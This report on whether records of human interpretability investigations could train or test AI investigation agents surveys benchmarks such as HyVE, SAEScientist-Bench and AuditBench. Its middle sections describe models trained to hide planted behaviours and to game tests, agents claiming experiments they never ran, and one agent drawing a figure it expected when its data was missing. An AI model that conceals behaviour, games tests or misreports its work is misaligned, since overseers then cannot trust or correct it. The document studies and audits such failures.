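# Using Traces of Human Interpretability Work to Train and Test Investigation Agents

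## Interpretability investigations, agents and traces

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its answers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and none of them are labeled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the effort to understand networks back to the 1980s and earlier. The name became common more recently, as separate groups studying image models and language models came together in one field.

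Most interpretability work consists of investigations. A researcher notices that a model does something, guesses at the mechanism, runs an experiment and revises the guess, often many times. A trace is a time-ordered record of such an investigation, with its hypotheses, experiments, results and decisions, including the ones the researcher abandoned. Language models can now run investigations too, so developers could use traces of human work to train or test them. Whether that would help depends on what an investigation involves and how much of it researchers publish.

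### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token position. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, activations travel along a "residual stream". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory, because each layer reads from it and adds to it without overwriting what was there. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, "attends" to the tokens with high weights, and carries information from them to the current position. MLP layers transform the information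 at each position separately. A circuit is a set of these components that together carry out one behaviour.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to express the layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is called an SAE feature and often matches a recognisable concept.

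Some standard tools only observe the model's computation. An attention pattern shows where a head attends, though Sawant and Krejčí caution that it does not show what information moves or whether the output depends on it. The logit lens converts the residual stream partway through the network into token scores, as if the model ended there. Other tools change the computation, so they give evidence about causes. Ablation removes a component by setting its activity to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a concept.

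### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the field's best-known investigations, examines how GPT-2 small performs a simple grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). An example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

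The researchers first measured the model's behaviour. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates with random names. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56. A model could do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The open question was whether GPT-2 small does anything like this.

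The team worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. That second sentence has no right answer, so the logit difference should fall if the head matters. This variant of activation patching, which they named path patching, identified very few heads. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others increased it, so those two normally push the model away from the right answer.

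The three helpful heads attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, so the team guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers passed names through each head's output weights alone. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team therefore named the three heads Name Mover Heads.

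The team used path patching to find which heads make the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the paths from four heads in layers 7 and 8 into the part of the Name Movers that determines where they attend shifted attention back towards "John". The team called these four S-Inhibition Heads, with S for subject, and tested what they transmit by building sentences that kept, scrambled or reversed two signals: the position of the repeated name and its identity. The logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for an intact position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T does the same for identity, with 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity. Heads in earlier layers supply the position signal by detecting that "John" has occurred before.

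Then the researchers removed all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed any others like them. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. The final 26-head circuit includes eight of these heads, called Backup Name Mover Heads.

To validate the whole account, the team ablated every attention head outside the circuit and left the MLP layers alone. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which is their measure of faithfulness. Completeness is a stricter test. It requires that when the same set of heads K is removed from the circuit C and the full model M, their average logit differences, F(C∖K) and F(M∖K), stay close. That held for random sets and for whole classes of heads. However, a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets where the two values differed by up to 3.09,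 or 87% of the original effect, which shows that the model uses something the circuit lacks.

The account still led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, compared with 0.4% when the addition was an extra mention of John.

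### What a trace would add

The paper traces a clean route from the output back to the input, but the actual investigation was messier. The team first ablated heads by replacing their activity with its average over ordinary IOI sentences. Removing the duplicate-detecting heads then seemed to do very little, because the average still encoded the fact that some name occurs twice. All that remains of this mistake in the paper is a short remark on why the averages come from sentences with three unrelated names. A person or an AI agent learning to do this work would learn more from the mistake than from the remark.

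Papers also mostly omit the reasons for stopping. Wang and colleagues are unusually candid in reporting that they skipped further checks on the duplicate-detecting heads for lack of time and arbitrarily chose a 2% effect as the cut-off for backup heads. Other decisions are visible only as a discrepancy, as when a workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads and the full paper counts 26. A trace would show which heads were added or removed, and on what evidence. It would also record the order of tests, so a reader could distinguish predictions from explanations made after the result.

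Some questions only arise later. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI*, a follow-up blog post, ran 9 million possible sentences through the model and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the original names, including "Lisa". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts. Averages over the whole data set had hidden the failures on particular names, and readers cannot tell from the original paper whether anyone had checked names individually.

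Retrospective accounts recover part of this. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with three of the paper's authors. His essay *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) discusses judgement calls such as where to start and when to change direction. But people who explain finished work already know how it ended, and they tend to make the process look neater than it was.

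### Agents and three uses of traces

A language model on its own returns text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the next experiments with a reason for each. It can request attention patterns, causal interventions and projections of activity onto the vocabulary. The run ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis and requests nothing more. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that agents do experiments far better with live access to a notebook, where a large model stays loaded from one step to the next.

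Developers have two main ways to train such an agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the actions in a set of demonstrations, so it needs good demonstrations. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives the task and everything that has happened so far, and is trained to produce the expert's next action. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives each of the model's own attempts a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It therefore needs a good way to score attempts.

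Human traces can serve as training data for both methods, either as demonstrations or as the basis of a reward for choosing what an expert chose.

Traces can also guide an agent without training it, if a developer puts the traces, or lessons from them, into the agent's prompt. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) does this with records of earlier experiments. It pairs each record (context, direction, action and outcome) with a short written lesson, and the lessons help the agent decide whether a new direction deserves more resources.

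The remaining use of traces is evaluation. Outcome evaluation covers only an agent's final explanation, while process evaluation covers the steps that led to it, which can be compared with an expert's trace. Checking the steps matters because a report can misdescribe the work behind it. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from the safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes agents that claim to have run ablation studies when their code shows none. But an expert's trace is an imperfect standard because two competent people may take different routes to the same answer. Some benchmarks, such as *AgenticInterpBench*, don't use human traces. It has 84 semi-synthetic circuits with 163 annotated components, so a grader can check an agent's explanation without knowing how a person would have reached it. The IOI circuit is a poor test of this kind because GPT-5 can describe it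 from memory.

### The case for and against

The argument for traces starts from a shortage of people to do interpretability work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "interpretability labor bottleneck" the field's most pressing challenge, because large models have far too many features for anyone to study by hand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic increasingly needs forensic investigations of unwanted behaviour, and that these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If relatively few people have the judgement for such investigations, recording how they work is one way to pass that judgement on.

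There is also some evidence that the research process holds information that papers lack. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) introduces ResearchTrails, a data set of decisions extracted from the code histories of AI research projects, including abandoned ideas. Written skills distilled from these histories improved frontier models' ability to produce the next decision on unseen projects more than skills distilled from the final papers did. The study also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with SFT and with RL that rewarded similarity to the human decision. This is encouraging, but a decision can resemble a human's without being good, and a code history includes a researcher's reasons only where someone wrote them down.

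The first objection to using traces is the small amount of data. In *DECODE* (2026), a study of how people diagnose faulty SAE explanations, three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each worked for about two hours. The study used in-depth cases rather than a larger controlled experiment because the field is young and the task requires specialist knowledge. Anyone collecting training data would face the same limit.

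Experts also have some bad habits. Barez argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that researchers choose tools by intuition or familiarity, with little systematic evidence about which works best for which problem. An agent that imitated them closely would learn the same preferences.

Strong models may also not need to learn from human work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in another model. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

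That result seriously challenges the idea, but it carries over only partly, because an idea for a starting point is much less than a full trace and those agents had benchmark scores to improve. Interpretability rarely has a metric that is as safe to optimise. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The crude circuit was slightly more faithful to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 against 0.46, but removing components at random showed that it was incomplete. An agent rewarded for faithfulness alone could have stopped at the crude circuit. A trace might teach the kind of judgement needed to go on and remove the Name Movers.

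### What researchers had tried by December 2026

A few searches on 6 December 2026 found no published project that had recorded interpretability researchers at scale and trained an agent on the recordings. One may still exist, since the searches were limited and a company could hold such data privately. The closest attempt found was ResearchTrails, which covers AI research in general. Interviews are more common than recordings. For example, Bau Lab's *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* invites researchers to talk about their interpretability work for 15 to 30 minutes.

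Other groups are building specialised investigators by different means. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for training superhuman interpretability assistants directly, on the grounds that this gives measurable progress. Transluce's *Research* page describes models being trained to test other models' behaviour and answer questions about it. Neither goal requires a record of how people investigate.

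Barez's agenda, from the University of Oxford, comes closer to learning from traces, though it is only a proposal. A doctor who doubts a medical model's advice would ask why the model gave it, and an agent would turn the question into competing hypotheses about the model's internals. Suppose a neuron responds to "patient age 72". It might detect age or risk factors in general, so the agent would try a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. Once it had located the fault, it would compare several possible corrections on held-out cases, apply the one with the fewest side effects and log the outcome to improve later choices of tool.

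Barez wants to judge an interpretation by success at fixing the fault rather than by agreement with researchers. The logs would fully count as traces, but of the agent's work. The human knowledge in them would come from doctors and other domain experts correcting the model's conclusions. The agenda includes no plan to record how an interpretability researcher would have tracked down the same fault.

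## Where current interpretability agents succeed and fail

Most published interpretability agents run on general-purpose language models. Their developers give them tools and instructions but don't train them on records of human investigations. Traces are worth collecting only for skills these agents lack, so it helps to know where the agents fail and why.

A team at MIT built some of the first interpretability agents. In December 2023 it presented FIND ("function interpretation and description"), a set of artificial functions that imitate computations inside trained networks. An agent can feed a function inputs and see its outputs, but not its code. One function imitates a neuron that responds to words for ground transportation. An agent that sees a high response to "car" might try planes and boats next, then write a description for a judge model to compare with the true one. Gordon (2024)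 reports in *AI agents help explain other AI systems* that the agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often missed noisy or irregular regions, probably because they tried too few inputs there, and did much better when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start with.

Several of the same researchers then built MAIA (2024), an agent for vision models. Agents of this kind generate and edit images to find out what a neuron responds to (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*). More recent agents work on language models. Their tasks range from explaining one component to uncovering a behaviour that the target model hides.

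### Circuits with a known answer

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench from networks that carry out known programs.

The networks come from two earlier projects, Tracr and InterpBench. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer whose weights carry out the program's steps. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like these, so InterpBench trains a second transformer to match the compiled one. The training gives each component in the circuit the same causal role as its counterpart in the compiled transformer and penalises contributions from components outside the circuit. The resulting network has realistic weights, and its designers still know what each part does.

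Khan and colleagues traced each component of the benchmark's 84 circuits to the program variable it computes, and gave it a short description and one of five role labels: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner. For example, one network computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its indicator is an MLP layer that detects each "x", and its aggregator is an attention head in the next layer that combines the detections. The circuits average just under two components, and the largest has ten.

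The team's agent, HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives a circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It works on one component at a time. In the observation stage, it plans what to look at, writes code to inspect attention patterns or activations, and summarises the results. It then proposes a role for the component. In the validation stage, it writes down which results would support or refute the hypothesis, then runs an ablation, activation patching or a similar intervention. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the agent's context, and the agent proposes another, up to three times. Once it has covered every component, it assigns the role labels and infers what the whole network computes.

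The team ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Correct role label | Description quality (0–1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

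Role labels are easier to guess than descriptions. Of the 163 components, 72 are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. Even the best models often got descriptions partly wrong. The description and task scores are conservative, because two language models judged each answer and the team kept the lower score. These scores also agreed well with human ratings on a sample of ten tasks.

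### Why validation fails

The agents rarely had trouble forming a first hypothesis. The team rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three strongest models averaged 1.94 on a sample of 17 components.

Most failures came later, when an agent had to test its idea. In one network that flags spam keywords, an MLP layer detects the keywords at each position. An agent guessed that the layer finds spam patterns by combining information from earlier tokens. Its test was to patch the layer at the spam positions, ablate one neuron, and check that performance dropped. A drop would show that the layer matters for spam detection, but not whether it uses information from earlier tokens, so the test could not catch the agent's mistake.

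Coding errors can make an investigation fail even when the plan is good. Of the four models, GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs ended in an error, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Claude wrote reliable code but made weaker plans. Common coding mistakes included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and off-by-one positions. Human traces seem an inefficient way to fix such errors, since better coding models and simpler libraries should reduce them anyway.

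Agents may also skip validation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed stages. It matched HyVE's 77% accuracy at inferring the network's task, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An evaluation of the agents' process would show this difference, which scoring only their task answers would miss.

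HyVE's fixed stages correct much of this without any training, which weakens the case for using traces to teach an agent *that* it should validate. But the stages cannot supply a good test. Removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, which is a fairly small loss for the step meant to separate right explanations from wrong ones. One possible reason is that many of the tests could not have exposed a wrong hypothesis.

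The team also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, uses to add three numbers. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of its ten components. Claude got eight right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, the best model at inferring tasks on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong. It often treated a logit lens reading as proof that a component caused the answer, although interventions showed that some of those components hardly mattered. One circuit is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that success on compiled programs may not carry over to ordinary trained models, where misleading signals are more common.

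HyVE and the similar circuit-analysis agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also start with the circuit already located. In a real investigation, someone has to find the relevant components first.

### Searching for the right feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents search for SAE features. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filings or clinical symptoms, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes up to 64 test texts per request, and a tool returns either the features that respond most strongly or the responses of features the agent has named. Good test texts include near misses, such as a Spanish translation of a Portuguese sentence. The agent decides when to stop and submits one feature.

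The team compares that feature with a reference that experts chose from Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features. The overall score is the average of three measures:

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept. If the submitted feature has average rank r among all features in the layer and the expert's has rank e, the score is 200e/(r + e), so matching the expert gives 100.
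- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. It equals 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the probability that the feature responds more to a random text about the concept than to a random control text. Negative values count as zero.
- **Steering** measures how far steering with the feature brings the concept into the model's output. A judge model rates the output from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over unsteered output or a random direction, whichever rates higher, as a percentage of the four-point scale.

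Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall scores of the ten agents, at 65.8, 65.4 and 65.0, which are too close to rank given the variation between runs. The expert features scored 85.6. The best activation score among the agents was 92.9, close to the experts' 98.9, but the best steering score was only 31.5, compared with the experts' 57.8.

The set-up explains at least some of the steering gap, which Tan and colleagues see as a weakness in causal validation. The agents could measure activations during the search but could not steer the model, so they could not test what the steering score would measure, whereas some of the expert features came from a public list of features that people already use for steering. A fairer test of skill would let agents steer before they submit.

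The agents' misreadings of their own data are better evidence of a missing skill. In two tasks, an agent ran the right control and then ignored the result. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but it submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). It scored 13.9 overall on the task. In the clinical symptoms task, GLM-5.2's feature responded strongly to a patient history that contained no symptoms, and the agent dismissed the response as negligible in its report.

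The same models can also do this well. When Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats, it found one that responded to sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", got strong responses to both, and correctly concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat". The models therefore have the skill but use it unreliably, and traces might make them more consistent.

More searching didn't guarantee a better result. Gemini 3.8 Flash went back to look for new candidates in 88% of its investigations and came sixth, while Kimi K3 did so in 17% and came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 chose the expert's feature about equally often but used different methods. Opus 5 usually tested the feature directly before accepting or rejecting it, whereas Sonnet 5 often passed over it without a test.

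Expert choices are also an imperfect standard. The feature GPT-5.6 Sol chose for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's choice did. But it responded only weakly, so its rank score was 4 out of 100 and its overall score was 64. A researcher who wanted the model to write in Portuguese might have preferred Sol's choice.

### Refining an explanation

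Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent finds features and explains them. One part compares activations across groups of prompts to find features that respond mainly to one group. Another takes a feature and a first guess at its meaning, then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the guess on seven measures, looks at the weakest scores and proposes a more precise version.

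Refinement can correct a plainly wrong explanation. One feature was first labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but after refinement the agent identified it as responding to informal French. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research remained almost equally well supported, so the agent reported that the feature has several meanings.

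The headline numbers are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined explanation ranked above the original for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original was ranked against up to four refined versions. If all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Claude and Gemini results are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's original explanations ranked first more often than chance would predict. Comparing only the original and final versions would be more informative.

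InterpAgent's ranking also leaves out causal tests by default. Steering is optional, so an explanation can rank first because it predicts when a feature is active, even if the feature doesn't affect the model's output.

### Uncovering hidden behaviour

In an audit, nobody tells the investigator which component or concept to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and being unfailingly positive only towards Anthropic researchers. The team taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it, which produced 56 target models.

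The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeds if a judge model finds any of the ten correct, which is a generous standard. The team ran 16 investigations per target with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The team then added one tool at a time. Some tools vary how the agent prompts the target or samples text from it, and others read or change its activations. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It has a second language model write a large, varied batch of inputs, runs the target on all of them, and returns the results. The agent did no better than with chat when it had the same sampling technique but had to write the inputs itself.

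The improvement came mainly from targets that had learned their behaviour from documents, where the success rate exceeded 80%. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it. The 58% therefore depends partly on how the team made the targets.

Tools that use the target's activations did worse overall. They raised the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%, but lowered it on targets with the stronger training against admission. Steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate across all targets to 22.3%.

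### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a judge model look for evidence of the hidden behaviour in the tool's output. Some tools that did well in this test made little difference to the agent's success. The team calls this the "tool-to-agent gap" and gives three causes.

The first is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the investigations that offered one of the sampling techniques, the agent never tried it. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues describe agents that call a useful tool five to ten times, too few to explore a model systematically, and then go back to ordinary conversation. A demonstration could teach agents to be more persistent, but the batch version of the tool largely removed the need.

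Noisy tools also distract agents. A target steered towards honesty often confesses to faults it doesn't have, and the agent follows the false lead. Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing agent that holds long test conversations with a model, had a similar effect. When the agent received them, it questioned the target about a third as often as usual and frequently pursued Petri's ideas at the expense of its own. In 64 investigations of a model that withholds information to protect animals, the agent succeeded 60 times with chat alone but only 37 times with the summaries. For a model that defers to users who are wrong, however, the summaries raised successes from 17 to 41.

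The remaining cause is that agents struggle to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target responds to impossible programming problems with code that only passes the given tests, and presents this as a full solution. The SAE tool showed active features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave the target an impossible problem.

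Human traces look most likely to help with the last of these three failures. A batch tool can make up for too few attempts, and a better tool can produce less noise. Getting from "unusual activity about programming formats" to a specific question takes judgement, and a trace could show how a person does it. Agents can sometimes do this already. On one group of targets, SAE features about AI governance helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

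### Better tools and stronger investigators

Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, so some of these failures may disappear with a better investigator, though the evidence so far is indirect.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AuditBench's standard investigator a new tool, a small trained add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own learned behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead is narrow. The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets, which suggests that the agent failed to use some of the correct descriptions it received.

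Activation-reading tools did not improve a stronger agent's predictions in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studies behaviours that arose without anyone planting them. In the main test, described in a summary of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the target's behaviour. It could also query the target's activations five times, with tools that had each helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The task involves prediction and not open-ended investigation, so it doesn't show what Opus 4.8 would score on AuditBench.

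One explanation is that conversation already reveals most of what the tools reveal. *Pando* (2026) tests this by controlling whether target models explain their decisions truthfully. When the models explained truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examines model internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that use gradients to trace which inputs influenced a decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE and circuit-tracing tools helped little.

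*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a similar pattern in medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. An agent limited to conversation did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Three tools that use activations all helped in audits of racial bias, but steering made audits of age bias less successful. Results also depend on how the target was trained. In an older set of small models, the logit lens revealed more about a planted quirk when training had damaged the model's general abilities less.

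Agents can also fail because of their tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly available oracles often give answers too vague to check, and invent details when pressed. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which an agent could have read directly. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude in their review of the field that current mechanistic tools such as these oracles bring no clear gains to interpretability agents.

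If a tool returns little reliable information, an agent trained on traces of experts using it will mostly learn to distrust it or use something else. That lesson is useful, but agents could learn it from far fewer examples than a large training set would contain.

### Research in a notebook

Benchmarks specify what counts as an answer, but Goodfire's researchers also use their agent, Scribe, on open questions, where it has to decide for itself when it has finished. The company asked an early version to find interesting SAE features in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Scribe rediscovered a feature that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported, which responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire also found that agents propose good follow-up experiments, and that their broad knowledge helps them notice patterns a machine-learning specialist could miss.

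The agents' main weakness was excessive optimism, which Goodfire divides into three habits. "Shortcutting" means cutting corners to produce a result, as when an agent that couldn't download a data set drew the figure it expected to see. "P-hacking" means presenting a poor result as a good one, such as by describing an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" or highlighting the one input in a hundred that worked. "Eureka-ing" means mistaking a bug for a breakthrough and accepting 100% accuracy without suspicion.

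Goodfire attributes these habits to the lack of a clear test of success. Software either passes its tests or doesn't, but a researcher has to judge when to accept a null result and when a finding looks too good to be true. The company describes this judgment as intuition that people build with experience and cannot state precisely. It adds that there is far less training data for running good experiments than for writing good software.

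Both points support using demonstrations, which can teach a skill that nobody can write down as rules. But a trace may not show when someone became suspicious, so a recording would have to capture why they checked a result as well as the check itself.

Goodfire has had some success with an easier remedy, which is to have a second agent review the first one's work, either afterwards or while the first is still running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment by reading the record of Claude Sonnet 4's session. Goodfire expects many of the bad habits to fade as models improve, and the models in its examples date from 2025. But the misread controls in SAEScientist-Bench show that newer models still have trouble interpreting results.

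The lack of long-term memory is a separate problem. Much of what a researcher knows about a project comes from old message threads, conversations and half-remembered failures. An agent that starts each session without this knowledge may repeat an experiment that the team abandoned months ago. Goodfire considers this a crucial limitation, and doubts that even the best written instructions can replace long-term memory. Training on other people's traces wouldn't help much, since the agent needs the history of its own project. But a trace of that project could serve as its memory if the agent can search it.

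### Which failures could demonstrations fix?

The table sorts the failures by the remedy that seems most likely to work. Training seems likely to help when the agent had the information it needed but made a poor choice. A better tool seems likely to help when the information was missing or unreliable, and memory when the agent or its team once had the information but the agent could no longer access it. These are inferences, because none of the studies trained its agent on human traces.

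| Failure | Example | Teachable by demonstration? | Needs better tools or memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that cannot refute the hypothesis | HyVE on the spam detector | Yes | No |
| A clue that never becomes a specific hypothesis | AuditBench, programming features | Yes | No |
| Treating a correlated signal as a cause | Gemini 3.1 Pro on the addition circuit | Yes | No |
| Ignoring the result of a control | Claude Opus 5 on Portuguese | Probably, since the model sometimes does this well | An automatic comparison could also catch it |
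| Explaining without any causal test | Claude Code on AgenticInterpBench | Yes | Fixed stages, as in HyVE, may be enough |
| Optimistic or misleading reports | Scribe | Partly, if traces include null results and doubts | A reviewing agent helps |
| Leaving a useful tool unused | AuditBench, sampling techniques | Partly | Tools: batch versions work well |
| Following false leads from a noisy tool | AuditBench, steering towards honesty | Partly | Tools: more reliable output |
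| Choosing features that steer weakly | SAEScientist-Bench | Unclear | Tools: let agents steer during the search |
| Vague or invented readings of activations | Activation oracles | No | Tools |
| Code errors | GPT-5.4 in HyVE | Not worth the cost | Tools: simpler libraries and better coding models |
| Forgetting what the project has already tried | Scribe | No | Memory |

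## What user studies show about human analysts

An agent trained on traces learns from the people who made them, so a developer needs to know how good those people are and how often two of them would reach the same conclusion. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied people who use interpretability tools, but most participants were data scientists using older tools. These tools explain a prediction by its inputs, for example by showing how much a person's age affected a forecast of their income. They don't examine circuits or SAE features, so the findings apply only partly to specialists in model internals. The existing studies of such specialists are very small.

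### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists which problems they often met in their work, then built these problems into a task to see whether other data scientists would notice them. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, the team replaced their age with 38, the average in the data. People often fill in missing values with the average, and here it made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

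Eleven employees of a large technology company each received a notebook with the data, a model and one of two tools. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input and can plot each one. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a more complex model's prediction among its inputs. They first explored freely, then answered questions that pointed towards the problems, such as how age was related to income. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem.

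Even so, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. Four questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the data used three names for the same kind of employer, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker". Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust, because people used the charts to explain away odd results instead of investigating them. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Another compared average ages and was reassured when the result matched SHAP's. But both results came from the same altered data, so they would have matched whether or not the data was sound. HyVE's agent made a similar mistake on the spam detector, where its test could not have exposed a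 wrong hypothesis.

The team then surveyed 197 people who had some machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Most respondents thought the model was ready for use. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately say what its score axis measured.

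Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was only −0.17, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in confidence. Choosing analysts by years of experience would have favored a participant with four years who saw no red flags in the rearranged charts over one with two months who worried about the spike in the late thirties.

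### Ready-made explanations

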